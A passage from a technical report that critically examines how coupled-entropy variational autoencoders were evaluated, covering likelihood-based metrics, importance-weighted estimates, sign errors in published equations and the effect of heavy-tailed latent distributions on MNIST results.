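A rise in Robustness alone therefore does not prove that a model is better, because it could come from hedging. Similarly, a rise in Decisiveness could come from unjustified certainty.

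Nelson argues for reporting all three metrics because hedging and excessive certainty both lower Accuracy, so a low Accuracy score could result from either. The gap between Robustness and Decisiveness widens when a forecaster is too certain and narrows when the forecaster hedges. The 2017 paper treats these two metrics as error bars around Accuracy and compares them with what a correct model would score on the same data. This comparison is needed because a wide gap might only mean that some cases are harder than others.

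A simulation in *Reduced Perplexity* shows what the error bars can add. Nelson classified points from Gaussian distributions after estimating their means and variances from only 25 samples. Using more of the ten available features helped at first, and with six features, 84% of the classifications were correct and Accuracy peaked at 0.63. Adding the other four did not improve the classifications, but Accuracy declined and Robustness fell to zero because the fitted Gaussians gave probabilities that were far too extreme. A heavy-tailed model of the same data classified 86% of the points correctly and reached an Accuracy of 0.69. A model with cut-off tails classified 75% correctly with four features, but its Accuracy was zero because it had assigned zero probability to some events that occurred.

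An alternative is to use only proper scores. Adding the right correction term to the loss behind Decisiveness turns it into the Brier score, the mean squared error of the reported probabilities. Nelson objects that the Brier score gives only a finite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that occurs. The uncorrected metrics also require only the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Both points favour Decisiveness and Robustness as diagnostics, but neither makes them suitable for choosing the best model.

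The metrics are also harder to interpret for images than for classifiers. A classifier's Decisiveness of 0.8 suggests that it is right about 80% of the time. For images, a Decisiveness of 10^−15 can't be read as a success rate, and it mostly reflects the image that the model reproduced best. Percentiles of the log-likelihoods would be steadier. In a test of 5,000 images, the first percentile depends on the worst 50, so one bad image cannot move it far.

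### Reconstruction likelihoods are not forecasts

Proper scoring assumes that the probabilities a model assigns to all possible outcomes sum to 1. Marginal likelihoods meet this condition, but reconstruction likelihoods do not, because the model receives each image as input before assigning it a probability. An autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would give every possible image a reconstruction likelihood near 1, so its Accuracy would be almost perfect even though it had learned nothing about which images are common.

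In a VAE, the KL term of the ELBO penalizes such copying because the term grows as the encoder makes its codes more precise. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 in each of 20 latent coordinates raises the KL term by about 46 nats, enough to cancel a 10^20-fold gain in reconstruction likelihood. A comparison based only on reconstruction likelihood would include the gain but not the KL increase that offsets it.

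Cao and colleagues computed the three metrics from reconstruction likelihoods. *Use of Student's t-Distribution for the Latent Layer* (2020) uses the same metrics to compare settings of the coupled VAE. Showing that one model assigns better probabilities to images than another requires the standard ELBO or an estimate of the marginal likelihood.

### Estimating the marginal likelihood

The gap between the ELBO and the marginal log-likelihood varies from model to model, so a model with a good decoder and a poor encoder can have a low ELBO. The standard method of importance weighting reduces the gap by averaging the weights p(x, z)/q(z|x) over k codes sampled from the encoder. The numerator of each weight is the prior density of the code times the decoder's probability for x. Dividing by q(z|x) corrects for some codes being much more likely under the encoder than under the prior. The average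 weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), and its logarithm is the importance-weighted estimate of ln p(x).

The three-pixel example from the start of the report, where μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ln p(x) = −1.238, shows the effect. Suppose we draw the codes 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from the encoder. Their weights are 0.419, 0.175 and 0.154. The ordinary ELBO estimate averages the logarithms of these weights, which gives −1.495. The importance-weighted estimate takes the logarithm of their average, which gives −1.389. This is still too low, mainly because none of the three codes was close to zero. Codes between 0 and 0.25 make up only 4.4% of the encoder's draws, but they account for about a fifth of p(x).

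*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) proved that the expected estimate never decreases as the number of draws k grows, and never exceeds ln p(x). An average of k weights equals the average of the means of all subsets of m weights. Since the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, the expected estimate from k draws is at least as high as that from m. If the weights have an upper limit, the estimate converges to ln p(x). *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) explains the improvement by noting that an average of many weights is less often close to zero, where the logarithm drops steeply.

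Burda and colleagues trained some models on the ordinary ELBO and others on importance-weighted versions with 5 or 50 draws, but scored every model with 5,000 draws per test image. On black-and-white MNIST digits, the ordinary VAE scored −86.76 nats, and the same architecture trained with 50 draws scored −84.78. Two later papers, *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (2016) and *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022), also used 5,000 draws to score models trained with different values of α, an adjustable parameter in their losses. The same protocol would work for models trained with different values of κ.

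Importance weighting can still fail badly when the encoder proposes the wrong codes. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, checked it against annealed importance sampling, a slower method that moves each code from the prior towards the codes that explain the image in thousands of small steps. On black-and-white digits, the importance-weighted estimate was about 1 nat too low. On digits with continuous pixel values, the errors were much larger, even with 200,000 draws per image:

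| Model | Importance-weighted estimate (nats) | Annealed estimate (nats) | Shortfall (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with 50 latent coordinates | 826 | 991 | 165 |
| VAE with 10 latent coordinates | 486 | 705 | 219 |

Both estimates ranked the larger model first, but importance weighting overstated its lead by 54 nats. Wu and colleagues checked the annealed estimates on images generated by each model. Because they knew the code behind each image, they could also run the method in reverse to get an upper bound. The upper and lower bounds were less than 2 nats apart for both VAEs. This check does not strictly cover real images, because their true codes are unknown.

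The shortfall was much smaller on training images than on test images, which suggests that the encoder had overfitted. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) offers a reason. The encoder receives the same images in every pass through the data, while the decoder receives freshly drawn codes, which are less likely to repeat.

This is a particular problem for Robustness. According to *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), a single trained encoder tends to return confidently wrong codes for out-of-distribution inputs. The image that determines Robustness is likely to be one that the encoder handles badly, so its estimated likelihood may be far below the true one. A low Robustness could then reflect a poor encoder rather than a model that assigns the image a low likelihood. Running the annealed method on the few hundred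 worst images would help separate the two explanations, with much less computation than running it on all of them.

### Why a changing loss cannot rank models

Training losses also can't be used to compare models trained with different values of κ if the loss formula depends on κ, because changing κ changes the loss even when the model stays the same.

Suppose a decoder gives 700 pixels of a digit the correct value with probability 0.95 and the other 84 with probability 0.3. Applying each loss to every pixel and adding up the results gives:

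| Loss | Total for the same image and decoder |
|---|---|
| Log loss | 137.0 |
| Power loss, s = 0.18 | 126.7 |
| Inverse-power loss, s = 0.18 | 149.0 |

The same decoder output looks better under the power loss than under the log loss, and worse under the inverse-power loss. The three losses use different scales, so their totals must be converted before they can be compared.

Cao and colleagues report that the total coupled loss fell as κ rose, which they cautiously interpret as a sign of improvement. They also warn that comparisons are confusing because "the metric itself is changing". They describe the coupled loss as penalizing outliers more heavily, but the reconstruction term printed in the paper is a power loss for each pixel, divided by 1 + κ. For the decoder in the example, this term falls from 137 at κ = 0 to 115 at κ = 0.1, a 16% drop that could be mistaken for improvement even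 though the network has not changed. The coupled KL term has the same problem because its formula also depends on κ.

After training, experimenters can compare models fairly by computing the standard ELBO, or an estimate of the marginal likelihood, with the same formula for every model. Decisiveness, Accuracy and Robustness also allow a fair comparison, because r stays fixed whatever κ the model was trained with. Their weaknesses come from the likelihoods used to compute them and from their dependence on a few images.

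### Pixels, units and random seeds

Even when computed with the same formula, likelihoods are not comparable if the models describe pixels differently. The likelihood of black-and-white pixels is a probability and cannot exceed 1, but the likelihood of continuous pixel values is a density, which can be enormous. This is why the log-likelihoods that Wu and colleagues report for continuous digits are positive. Their main experiments used a Gaussian decoder with one fixed variance. When they let the variance differ between pixels, a VAE reached at least 2,200 nats, in part because such a model can take advantage of border pixels being nearly always black. Neither the fixed-variance nor the variable-variance scores are comparable with the −86.76 nats on black-and-white digits. Burda and colleagues add that even the method of converting grey pixels to black and white can change the results considerably.

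Many VAE papers skip the conversion and apply the black-and-white formula, x ln y + (1 − x) ln(1 − y), directly to grey values x between 0 and 1. *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) points out that this is common but incoherent as probability theory, since the formula describes pixels that can only be 0 or 1. It also limits the scores of images with grey pixels. A half-grey pixel contributes at most ln 0.5, when the decoder outputs y = 0.5. An image with 100 such pixels along the edges of its strokes therefore cannot have a "likelihood" above 2^−100, or about 10^−30, even if the decoder reproduces it exactly. An image with sharper edges has a higher limit. Cao and colleagues used this formula on MNIST's greyscale digits, so part of the spread in their likelihoods comes from the images themselves.

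Likelihoods of whole images also make differences look dramatic. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of pixels makes differences much easier to judge and allows comparison across images of different sizes. For example, an Accuracy of 10^−43.75 is −100.7 nats per image, or −0.128 nats for each of the 784 pixels, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.88 per pixel. Making the image ten billion times more likely is a real improvement, but it raises that probability only to 0.91.

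Finally, two training runs with identical settings produce different networks, because the initial parameters and the order of the training images are random. The 2022 paper on alpha-divergences repeated each experiment with three random seeds and plotted the variation. Three seeds are few, but a single run cannot show whether a difference comes from the loss or from chance. Repetition is especially important for Robustness, since a small change in how one network handles one odd digit can shift the result by many orders of magnitude. Reporting the logarithm of each metric for every seed would show that instability, whereas an average of the raw values would be dominated by the run with the largest value.

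## How does the coupled-entropy loss work, and what did it do on handwritten digits?

The coupled VAE is an ordinary VAE with a different training loss. Cao and colleagues described it in a 2019 preprint and a revised 2022 article. They replaced the logarithms in both terms of the ELBO with coupled logarithms, so that the model would give fewer images extremely low probabilities. The coupled VAE reconstructed handwritten digits better than the ordinary one, but it is unclear whether the treatment of outliers was responsible. The printed equations contain sign errors, and the published figures suggest that the new loss mainly reduced the penalty on the encoder for being very precise.

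### Building the coupled ELBO

The coupled logarithm is ln_κ x = (x^κ − 1)/κ, which becomes the natural logarithm as κ goes to zero. For positive κ, it grows faster than the natural logarithm as x increases, but never falls below −1/κ as x shrinks towards zero. Applying it to a probability p therefore gives a different loss from applying it to the inverse, 1/p. When p = 0.000001 and κ = 0.1, the ordinary log loss is 13.8, ln_κ(1/p) is 29.8, and −ln_κ(p) is only 7.5.

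The coupled entropy uses inverse probabilities. For a distribution p over a variable with d dimensions, it is

H_κ(p) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ ln_κ( pᵢ^(−2/(1+dκ)) ).

The power of 2 suits Gaussian and Student's t distributions, whose formulas contain the squared distance from the centre, and the ½ cancels this power when κ is zero. The weights Pᵢ come from the escort distribution, which is p raised to the power 1 + s and renormalised, with s = 2κ/(1+dκ). Raising κ therefore increases the penalty when an improbable outcome occurs but reduces that outcome's weight in the average. Nelson (2026) proves in *The unique, universal entropy for complex systems* that the coupled entropy is the only one to meet a particular set of requirements for complex systems. Whether it also makes a good training loss for a VAE has to be tested by experiment.

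The ordinary KL term averages −ln p(z) minus −ln q(z|x) over codes from the encoder. Replacing both logarithms gives the coupled divergence, here for one latent coordinate:

D_κ = ½ E_Q[ ln_κ( p(z)^(−2/(1+κ)) ) − ln_κ( q(z|x)^(−2/(1+κ)) ) ]

E_Q is the average over the escort distribution of the encoder's Gaussian. The escort distribution has the same mean as the Gaussian and a slightly smaller variance (15% smaller at κ = 0.1). The coupled divergence penalizes codes far from the origin more than the ordinary KL term does. If the encoder's variance is very small, moving its mean from 0 to 4 raises the KL term by 8 and the coupled divergence by 19 at κ = 0.1.

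The other term measures reconstruction. If yᵢ is the decoder's probability that pixel i is on, and xᵢ is the pixel's actual value, Cao and colleagues define the coupled reconstruction loss as

H_κ(x, y) = −½ Σᵢ [ xᵢ ln_κ( yᵢ^(2/(1+κ)) ) + (1 − xᵢ) ln_κ( (1 − yᵢ)^(2/(1+κ)) ) ].

They compute it from a single code per image. The full training loss is D_κ + H_κ, which should reduce to the ordinary negative ELBO at κ = 0.

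### The intended effect on outliers

In their 2019 preprint, Cao and colleagues give two reasons why the loss should make a VAE more robust. First, the coupled entropy penalizes low probabilities more heavily, which forces the model to raise the probability of outliers in the training set. Outliers in the test set should then also get higher probabilities. Second, in the physics behind the coupled entropy, κ represents long-range correlation between the states of a system. Correlated samples contain less information than independent ones, so the loss discounts the available information. The researchers conclude that this "forces the trained model to have more certainty", which is puzzling, since less information would normally justify less certainty. In their 2022 article, they describe robustness as the dampening of extreme probabilities, which fits the first reason better.

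The preprint also defines a coupled score for a set of N test images with likelihoods p₁, …, p_N:

S_κ = (1/κ) ( (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ^(−2κ/(1+κ)) − 1 ).

At κ = 0.5, this equals the inverse-power loss that the Robustness metric is based on, up to a constant factor. Cao and colleagues present the coupled loss as a way to use this metric in training.

However, the score applies to the likelihoods of whole images, while the training loss adds up contributions from single pixels. Suppose a decoder gives each of the 784 pixels of one image a probability of 0.9. For another image, it gets 776 pixels exactly right but gives the other eight a probability of about 0.00003 each. Both images have a log loss of 82.6, so they count equally toward Robustness. A pixel-by-pixel inverse-power loss at κ = 0.1, with the same constants as the coupled loss, is 76 for the first image and 221 for the second. This loss is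 severe for a few confident mistakes but adds no special penalty for an image that is slightly wrong everywhere. A rare style of handwriting could produce either pattern.

### Sign errors in the printed equations

The reconstruction term printed in the 2022 article applies the coupled logarithm to a positive power of the pixel's probability. With s = 2κ/(1+κ), a pixel with probability p contributes (1 − p^s)/(2κ), which is the power loss divided by 1 + κ. At κ = 0.1, no pixel can add more than 5 to the loss, however badly the decoder predicts it. The inverse-probability form would be (p^−s − 1)/(2κ), which has no upper limit. For a pixel with p = 0.000001, the printed form gives 4.6 and the inverse form gives 57.

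The loss needs the inverse form to serve its stated purpose. The printed form instead gives an improbable pixel less influence on training than the ordinary log loss would. The same positive power appears in the preprint, and the appendix of the 2022 article derives the term by substituting a coupled logarithm for each ordinary one, so this is not an isolated misprint. Although −ln p and ln(1/p) are equal, their coupled versions, −ln_κ(p) and ln_κ(1/p), are different functions unless κ = 0.

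The divergence term uses inverse probabilities, but the 2022 article prints its two parts in the wrong order, subtracting the prior's contribution from the encoder's. As κ goes to zero, the printed expression becomes the negative of the KL divergence, so minimising it would drive the encoder's distributions away from the prior. The article also multiplies the contributions of the latent coordinates, whereas ordinary KL terms for independent coordinates are added.

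The preprint has the correct order within the divergence, but its reconstruction term has a stray minus sign in front of the part for pixels that should be off. This would reward the decoder for getting those pixels wrong. A network trained on either set of equations as printed could hardly have produced the published results, which include recognisable digits and positive divergences.

Nelson, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) give a later version of the loss in *Variational Inference Optimized Using the Curved Geometry of Coupled Free Energy*. It puts the prior's contribution first and uses inverse powers in both terms, which supports the reading that the loss was always meant to use inverse probabilities. They also note that the original design drew its latent samples from an ordinary Gaussian. In the newer version, both the latent codes and the decoder have heavy-tailed distributions, and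 the coupled logarithm cancels the power in the decoder's density. The reconstruction loss then reduces to the squared error with different constants, so it no longer gives badly reconstructed images the extra weight that a pixel-by-pixel inverse-power loss would.

### Results on clean digits

Cao and colleagues trained VAEs with 20 latent coordinates on MNIST and scored the reconstructions of 5,000 images. The networks were small. *Use of Student's t-Distribution for the Latent Layer*, a 2020 follow-up that kept the original architecture, lists two layers of 500 units each for the encoder and the decoder. According to the preprint, training lasted 100 passes through the data in batches of 5,000 images, which comes to only about 1,200 parameter updates with 60,000 training images. The ordinary VAE may not have finished learning by then, in which case a loss that only speeds up training would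 also appear to improve the model.

The published results for each coupling are as follows, where σ is the encoder's standard deviation for a latent coordinate:

| κ | Decisiveness | Accuracy | Robustness | Range of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^−15 | 2.4 × 10^−39 | 1.4 × 10^−79 | 0.09 to 0.72 |
| 0.025 | 6.6 × 10^−15 | 5.9 × 10^−35 | 9.9 × 10^−81 | 0.02 to 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 7.2 × 10^−12 | 5.8 × 10^−32 | 1.3 × 10^−73 | 0.001 to 0.09 |
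| 0.1 | 1.3 × 10^−12 | 7.1 × 10^−29 | 2.6 × 10^−71 | 0.00007 to 0.06 |

Accuracy rose at every step, by a factor of about 3 × 10^10 in all. This is a gain of 24 nats per image, or 0.03 nats per pixel, and it raises the typical probability of a pixel from 0.893 to 0.921. Consistent with this small gain per pixel, Cao and colleagues report small improvements in the detail and clarity of the images. They point to a 4 that the ordinary VAE turned into something like a 9 and the coupled VAE reproduced correctly.

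Robustness fell by a factor of 14 between κ = 0 and κ = 0.025 before rising. A single image could have caused the dip, because with 5,000 images Robustness always lies between the lowest likelihood and about 350,000 times that value. The same bounds show that the worst reconstruction improved along with Robustness at κ = 0.1. The lowest likelihood was at most 1.4 × 10^−79 for the ordinary VAE and at least 7 × 10^−77 for the coupled one, an increase of at least 500 times.

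The table has one value per setting, with no repeated training runs to show how much the metrics vary by chance. Results for VAEs with two latent coordinates suggest that they can vary widely. In the 2022 article, Robustness in two dimensions rose from 5.0 × 10^−170 at κ = 0, the ordinary VAE, to 5.2 × 10^−144 at κ = 0.075, a gain of 26 orders of magnitude. The 2020 follow-up also trained an ordinary VAE with two latent coordinates, for 500 passes through the data, and its Robustness was 1.2 × 10^−258. Robustness therefore differs by 88 orders of magnitude between the two ordinary VAEs, over three times as much as the reported gain. Their Accuracy values, 1.2 × 10^−63 and 2.3 × 10^−58, are much closer.

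In the two-dimensional models, as κ rose, the means of the codes moved towards the origin and the clusters of codes for each digit became tighter. The standard deviations shrank towards zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the means had moved closer to the prior and the standard deviations further from it.

In the 20-dimensional models, the standard deviations were generally smallest for images with likelihoods near the Robustness value and largest for those near Decisiveness. The encoder therefore gave the most precise codes to the images that the model reproduced worst. Complicated digits may need more precise codes, but a small standard deviation does not mean that the model reproduced an image well.

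### Results on corrupted digits

MNIST-C is a set of MNIST digits with artificial damage. Cao and colleagues used five kinds: Gaussian noise, a glass-like blur, impulse noise (random black or white pixels), shot noise (fluctuations like those of a camera in dim light) and shear, which slants the digit. All three metrics improved for all five kinds of damage. With Gaussian noise, raising κ from 0 to 0.1 increased Accuracy from 10^−57.2 to 10^−42.9, Robustness from 10^−109.2 to 10^−87.0 and Decisiveness from 10^−16.8 to 10^−13.6.

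The article also lists the average values of the two loss terms:

| Corruption | Reconstruction loss, κ = 0 | Reconstruction loss, κ = 0.1 | Divergence, κ = 0 | Divergence, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 131.6 | 98.9 | 23.9 | 18.4 |
| Glass blur | 196.1 | 145.1 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Impulse noise | 170.7 | 111.8 | 24.2 | 18.5 |
| Shot noise | 98.9 | 73.4 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| Shear | 114.1 | 84.9 | 24.8 | 18.6 |

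The reconstruction losses fell by 25% to 35%. They also varied widely from image to image, with standard deviations of 23 to 55. Cao and colleagues call the visual improvement modest for the corrupted digits too.

The meaning of these results depends on whether reconstructions were compared with the clean digit or the damaged one that went into the encoder, because only a match with the clean digit would show that the model had removed the damage rather than copied it. The article describes the metrics as the likelihood that a reconstruction matches "the original image", which could mean either.

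Unless the shear was very slight, the score probably compared each reconstruction with the sheared input rather than the upright original. MNIST contains plenty of slanted handwriting, so a VAE should reproduce a sheared digit as a slanted digit. Compared with the upright original, that reconstruction would have ink in the wrong places. Forty misplaced pixels, each assigned a probability of 0.05, would add 120 nats to the loss. But the ordinary VAE's loss for sheared digits was only 25 nats higher than the 88.9 nats implied by its Accuracy on clean digits.

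If the same procedure applied to the other corruptions, the coupled VAE became better at reproducing noise and blur. This could still be useful, since a model that gives damaged inputs a reasonable probability is robust in one sense. But it would not show that the model can recover a digit from a damaged image, because a model that copied its input more closely would achieve the same gain.

### What the published figures reveal about the loss

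The published averages give some evidence of which formulas the experiments used. For Gaussian noise at κ = 0, an Accuracy of 10^−57.2 corresponds to an average log loss of 57.2 × ln 10 = 131.7, and the article lists a reconstruction loss of 131.6. These should agree because the coupled loss equals the log loss at κ = 0. But they also agree at κ = 0.1, where Accuracy implies a log loss of 98.8 and the article lists a reconstruction loss of 98.9.

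The printed power loss cannot explain this match, because it is always smaller than the log loss divided by 1 + κ and so could have been at most 89.8. The simplest explanation is that the column contains the ordinary log loss at every κ. An inverse-power loss could also explain the match, because dividing by 1 + κ roughly cancels the extra penalty when most pixels are well predicted. For example, if a decoder gives 700 pixels a probability of 0.95 and 84 pixels a probability of 0.3, the log loss is 137.0 and the inverse-power loss at κ = 0.1 is 135.6.

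Cao and colleagues' warning about a changing metric applies to the divergence. But if the column contains ordinary log losses, the reconstruction improvements of 26 to 59 nats are real gains on a fixed scale.

The divergence figures match a version of the formula that treats all 20 latent coordinates together, with 1 + 20κ in place of 1 + κ. This is how Nelson and colleagues write the loss in 2025. For d coordinates it can be rearranged as

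D_κ = (1/2κ) ( E_Q[ p(z)^(−s) ] − E_Q[ q(z|x)^(−s) ] ), with s = 2κ/(1 + dκ).

As the encoder becomes more precise, its density q at the sampled codes grows without limit, so q^(−s) shrinks to zero and the second average disappears. The first average settles at a finite value. If the means are at the origin, the whole divergence therefore approaches a limit of

(2π)^(dκ/(1+dκ)) / (2κ).

For 20 coordinates, the limits and the published values compare as follows:

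| κ | Calculated limit | Published divergence for the five corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 36.9 | 29.4 to 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 25.1 | 25.5 to 26.1 |
| 0.075 | 20.1 | 20.9 to 21.8 |
| 0.1 | 17.0 | 18.0 to 18.6 |

From κ = 0.05 up, the published values lie just above the limit, and means slightly away from the origin would explain the excess. Other readings of the formula fit the published values badly. At κ = 0.1, with every σ at or below 0.06, adding 20 one-dimensional divergences would give at least 41, and multiplying them, as the printed formula does, would give more than a million.

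The calculation suggests that the divergence fell because it had nearly reached its limit, and that limit falls as κ rises. Cao and colleagues instead interpret the fall as an improvement in the latent representation.

This kind of limit also explains why the standard deviations collapsed. Reducing σ from 0.06 to 0.006 in all 20 coordinates raises the ordinary KL term by 46 nats but the coupled divergence at κ = 0.1 by only 0.7. The encoder can therefore make its codes ten times more precise with little added penalty, which helps the decoder. The preprint attributes the clearer images to the reduced fluctuation of z.

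Training failed when the loss became infinite, which happened in the 53rd pass through the data at κ = 0.2 and in the eighth at κ = 0.5, the value at which the coupled score matches the Robustness metric. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the coupled loss approaching infinity faster as κ rises. The printed reconstruction term could not have caused it, since its total for 784 pixels cannot exceed 1,960 at κ = 0.2 or 784 at κ = 0.5. An inverse-power reconstruction loss might have. So might the shrinking σ, because a program that computes a Gaussian density has to divide by σ and fails when σ reaches zero.

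The source of the improvement depends on which reconstruction term the training program used:

- With the ordinary log loss, only the divergence term changed, and the gains came from looser control of the latent codes.
- With the printed power loss, improbable pixels had less influence than in an ordinary VAE, so the gains occurred despite the treatment of outliers.
- With the inverse-power loss, the emphasis on badly predicted pixels may have helped, but the cheaper precision would have helped at the same time.

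Training one model with only the reconstruction term changed and another with only the divergence term changed would separate these effects.

### The cost in the latent space

In their 2022 article, Cao and colleagues contrast the coupled VAE with the β-VAE, which trades reconstruction quality against the KL term. They argue that the coupled VAE improves both at once. Their claim relies on the coupled divergence, but readers can check it roughly by putting the published ranges of σ into the ordinary KL formula.

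At κ = 0.1, no σ was larger than 0.06. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.06, the ordinary KL term is 2.3 nats per coordinate, or 46 nats over 20 coordinates. Any smaller σ or non-zero mean would increase it. If every σ were 0.00007, the lower end of the range, the total would be 181 nats.

The article does not list a 20-dimensional KL term for clean digits. On the corrupted ones, the ordinary VAE's was between 22 and 25 nats, so about 24 is a reasonable estimate. Combining it with the log losses implied by Accuracy gives an approximate comparison:

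| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction log loss | 88.9 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary KL term | about 24 | at least 46 |
| Negative ELBO | about 113 | at least 111 |

This estimate is calculated from published ranges. Even if every σ were at its maximum, the case most favourable to the coupled VAE, the 24-nat gain in reconstruction would almost disappear. The coupled model had the worse ELBO if the geometric mean of σ over the coordinates was below about 0.055, which seems likely because the values ranged down to 0.00007. In that case, the coupled VAE resembles a β-VAE with a weight below 1 on the KL term, which also gives better reconstructions but codes that fit the prior less well.

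The balance could be different for damaged digits. With impulse noise, the reconstruction loss fell by 59 nats, enough to offset the penalty for a typical σ as small as 0.01. The published ranges of σ come from tests on clean digits, so they cannot establish whether the reduction outweighed the penalty. Computing the ordinary ELBO of the trained models would answer this.

A poor fit to the prior would also affect the images the model generates from scratch. Judging from the published divergences, the squared distance of the codes from the origin averaged only about 2 at κ = 0.1, compared with 20 for draws from a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian prior. The decoder would therefore have trained on codes from a small region around the origin, where a draw from the prior would almost never land. Cao and colleagues show that images decoded from a two-dimensional grid of codes became sharper as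 κ rose, but two dimensions are a much easier case because a draw from the prior often lands near the origin.

### Inputs that the experiments left out

Cao and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence from a shallow network, and they planned to test deeper networks on CIFAR-10. They also advise caution about the size of the improvement because it varied widely from image to image. They suggest giving the latent variables a heavy-tailed distribution to counter the shrinking standard deviations.

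All the test images were clean or damaged digits, so the experiments provide no evidence about over-confidence on out-of-distribution inputs such as letters or clothing. If the coupled VAE owes its gains to more precise codes, it may also reconstruct such images better, which would make reconstruction error less useful for detecting them. The experiments did not deliberately contaminate the training set either, so they do not show whether the loss would keep a VAE from learning the noise along with the digits.

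## What does a heavy-tailed latent distribution add to the coupled model?

The coupled VAE of Cao and colleagues changed the loss but still drew its codes from Gaussians. The same research group has also tried Student's t distributions for the codes, in two projects. In the first, on handwritten digits, a heavier tail improved the worst reconstructions but made typical ones worse. In the second, on photographs of faces, the group found a way to train with tails of any weight, and most of its models reconstructed faces better than an ordinary VAE. But one of these better models had almost exactly Gaussian codes, so the heavy tail is unlikely to explain the improvement.

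### Varying the tail and the loss separately

In *Use of Student's t-Distribution for the Latent Layer*, Chen, Svoboda and Nelson replaced the Gaussian noise ε in the sampling formula z = μ + σε with draws from a Student's t distribution with coupling κ_D. They trained with the coupled loss and set its coupling, κ_L, separately. Each coupling was either 0 or 0.15, which gave four models, all with two latent coordinates and the same starting random seed. At κ_D = 0.15, the noise has 6.7 degrees of freedom and falls more than three units from the centre about once in 47 draws, compared with once in 370 for a Gaussian.

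| κ_D (tail) | κ_L (loss) | Decisiveness | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^−16 | 2.3 × 10^−58 | 1.2 × 10^−258 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 7.2 × 10^−9 | 2.3 × 10^−64 | 2.0 × 10^−189 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 6.6 × 10^−13 | 5.4 × 10^−44 | 2.0 × 10^−159 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.2 × 10^−16 | 3.7 × 10^−52 | 5.7 × 10^−128 |

Decisiveness was best with the heavy tail alone, Accuracy with the coupled loss alone, and Robustness with both. The heavy tail lowered Accuracy by 14 nats per image with the ordinary loss and by 19 with the coupled loss. It raised Robustness by 69 and 31 orders of magnitude, respectively. It raised Decisiveness by a factor of 56 million with the ordinary loss but lowered it by a factor of about 1,600 with the coupled loss.

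The reversal could be due to chance. The gains in Robustness are large enough to show that the worst reconstruction improved in these runs, but one seed is not enough to tell whether it would improve again. Under either loss, the heavy tail added less than the difference of 88 orders of magnitude between this ordinary VAE and Cao and colleagues' two-dimensional one.

Plots of the latent codes suggest why Accuracy fell. With the heavy tail, the clusters for different digits moved further apart, but the codes within each cluster also scattered more. Chen, Svoboda and Nelson point to the digit 5. When both couplings were 0.15, its codes scattered badly and the model reproduced it poorly. The decoder also receives codes far from μ more often during training, which probably makes it more tolerant of unusual codes but less exact on typical ones.

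The design was limited because it combined heavy-tailed noise with a divergence term that compared the codes with a standard Gaussian prior. That prior's log-density contains a z²/2 term, so an ordinary KL divergence from it depends on the variance of the noise. For t-distributed noise with scale σ, the variance is σ²/(1 − 2κ), which is 1.43σ² at κ = 0.15. At κ = 1/2 the variance becomes infinite, and so would the KL divergence. The researchers planned to give the prior a matching tail and to try negative couplings, which would tighten the clusters.

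### Sampling from the escort distribution

In 2025, Nelson and colleagues gave the prior, the encoder and the decoder t distributions with the same coupling, κ. Their loss, the coupled free energy, is a coupled version of the negative ELBO. κ can take any positive value, even one for which the encoder's distribution has no finite variance, because the training program draws its codes from the escort distribution instead. The t³-VAE of Kim and colleagues also uses t distributions throughout, but with a different divergence.

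The algebra is short in one dimension. The encoder's density is proportional to

(1 + κ(z − μ)²/σ²)^(−(1+κ)/(2κ)).

- The escort distribution raises this density to the power 1 + 2κ/(1+κ), or (1+3κ)/(1+κ), and renormalises it. The exponent becomes −(1+3κ)/(2κ).
- The result is another t distribution. Its coupling κ′ must satisfy (1+κ′)/κ′ = (1+3κ)/κ, which gives κ′ = κ/(1+2κ). This is the same as adding two degrees of freedom.
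- The number multiplying (z − μ)² has not changed, so κ′/σ′² = κ/σ², and the new squared scale is σ′² = σ²/(1+2κ).
- A t distribution with κ′ below 1/2 has variance σ′²/(1 − 2κ′). Here 1 − 2κ′ = 1/(1+2κ), so the variance is σ² for every positive κ.

Nelson (2025), in *On the uniqueness of the coupled entropy*, proves this as part of a result for a wider family of distributions. Some examples show how much the escort distribution changes the tail:

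| κ | Degrees of freedom | Variance | Escort degrees of freedom | Escort squared scale | Escort variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.25σ² | 12 | 0.83σ² | σ² |
| 0.5 | 2 | infinite | 4 | 0.5σ² | σ² |
| 1 | 1 | not finite | 3 | 0.33σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.1 | not finite | 2.1 | 0.048σ² | σ² |

The case κ = 1 is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. About one Cauchy draw in five lands more than 3σ from the centre, compared with only one in 72 from its escort distribution.

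Finite variance matters because z = μ + σε, so the gradient the encoder uses to learn σ is the gradient for z multiplied by ε. With Cauchy noise, the average of ε² is infinite, so a single draw can produce a very large gradient, and a larger batch does not reliably help. With noise from the escort distribution, the average of ε² is 1 at every κ. Rare large draws still occur, and the average of ε⁴ is infinite when κ ≥ 1/2. Nelson and colleagues also capped the overall size of each gradient, which would have limited the effect of such draws.

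At a very large κ, such as 100,000, only about one draw in 200,000 from the escort distribution lands more than σ from μ, and those few draws account for nearly all the variance. Unless the encoder learns a very large σ, the decoder receives practically the same code for an image every time, as in an ordinary autoencoder.

### What the new loss penalises

The fixed variance also gives the divergence an exact formula. For one latent coordinate and a standard t prior, the result of Nelson and colleagues rearranges to

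D = (C/2κ) [ 1 + κ(μ² + σ²) − (1 + κ) σ^(2κ/(1+κ)) ],

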